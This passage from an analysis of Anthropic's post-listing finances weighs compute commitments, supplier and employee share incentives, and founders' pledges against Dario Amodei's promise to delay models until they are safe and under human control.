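Neither guardian can vote to cancel Anthropic's financial commitments. By the end of September 2026, the company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and related buildings and equipment, according to The Tech Portal. About $70 billion of this falls due within twelve months.

The listing makes Anthropic's next few years much easier financially. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Zinner puts the proceeds from the public offering and the private share sale held alongside it at about $117 billion after fees. The total is nearly $249 billion, more than three times what Anthropic owes in the first year.

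Suppose delaying a new model by a year cut Anthropic's revenue by 25%. Anthropic took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so at that rate it would lose about $17 billion over the year. It could cover the loss from its savings and still have more than $230 billion, so a guardian could hardly claim that Anthropic had to release the model.

A permanent loss of customers would be far more serious. After spending all its cash, Anthropic would still have to find nearly $650 billion to meet its commitments. Over ten years, that is about $65 billion a year before staff costs, close to its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. These contracts make sense only if Anthropic keeps growing quickly. A guardian who allows such commitments makes later delays more expensive, even if nobody presented the contracts as a decision about safety.

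Anthropic would still owe many of its bills if it slowed down. It has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. If it delayed a product, it could use the spare computers for safety research, which might make the delay more useful. But those computers would bring in no revenue, and managers would be aware of their cost every day.

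Some of the suppliers are also shareholders. Seven companies bought $26 billion of Class N stock in the private sale: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. They gained no general votes. Zinner points out that suppliers have rights in their contracts instead, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw financing and remedies if it fails to pay rent. This doesn't show that any supplier has used those rights to influence Anthropic's safety decisions.

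The private sale reduced the suppliers' leverage in one respect. Google paid $10 billion and AMD $2.5 billion, and both payments counted toward financing they had already promised on certain conditions. Anthropic no longer has to meet those conditions to get the $12.5 billion, so the suppliers can no longer threaten to withhold it.

Employees also have reason to watch the share price, because much of their wealth depends on it until they can sell freely. The Tech Portal reports that employees who were not founders could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day of trading, while most existing holders had to wait up to 180 days to sell freely. The founders had to wait up to a year. The shares opened at $111.50 on Thursday and closed at $88.91 on Friday, so an employee holding 100,000 of them would have lost more than $2.2 million on paper.

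A board that ordered a long delay during the waiting period would be asking employees to accept a large, visible loss. OpenAI's directors faced a similar problem in 2023, when employees were about to sell shares. The pressure may ease once employees have sold some of their stock and bought other investments, because they then have less to lose if the price falls. They can also afford to resign if they think Anthropic has abandoned its mission or the trust has gone too far.

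The founders are under the same pressure on a larger scale. Each has about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity, which would leave each of them about $4 billion. If a delay reduced the share price by 10%, a founder would lose about $400 million and the charities would lose about $1.6 billion. The pledge greatly reduces a founder's selfish reason to avoid the delay, but it also means that a higher share price would fund more charitable work, which is another reason to avoid it.

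### Amodei's promise

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised Anthropic would pace the training and release of its AI systems for as long as it took to be confident they were safe and would remain under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", he wrote, according to Hindustan Times. He argued that the money from the listing strengthened the company's resolve to do the right thing.

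The argument has some force, because Anthropic's cash could pay for a long delay. Its founders have also turned down some business. Anthropic said in the prospectus that it had chosen not to develop image and video generators so that it could use its computers for research and safety. This is modest evidence of restraint, because a company may also make more money by concentrating on what it does best.

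Amodei's promise goes further than what Anthropic told investors. As thezvi reads the October filing, the company would slow the development of advanced AI only as part of an industry-wide effort. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve its own AI. Amodei's promise is compatible with what the company told investors if Anthropic can always make its models safe without falling far behind. If it cannot, Amodei will have to either break his promise or let Anthropic fall behind its rivals.

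The promise is not part of Anthropic's charter, so it does not bind the founders or the directors. But the prospectus helps a board that wants to keep the promise. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warned investors its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, which makes it harder for investors to claim later that they were not warned.

The listing also made it easier for stockholders who care about the mission to sue over the balancing duty. They now need only $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offering price, instead of 2% of the company, worth about $22 billion. A small charity or a few employees could afford the $2 million stake, though they would still have to overcome the law's generous protection for directors.

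No public dispute tested Amodei's promise in the first two days of trading. Before the listing, Anthropic had defended its limits on military uses of its models against the Defense Department, but it had also temporarily withdrawn two models during a dispute with the Trump administration. A clearer test would come if Anthropic's researchers considered a model unsafe while a competitor was selling a better one and the next payments for computing power were due.
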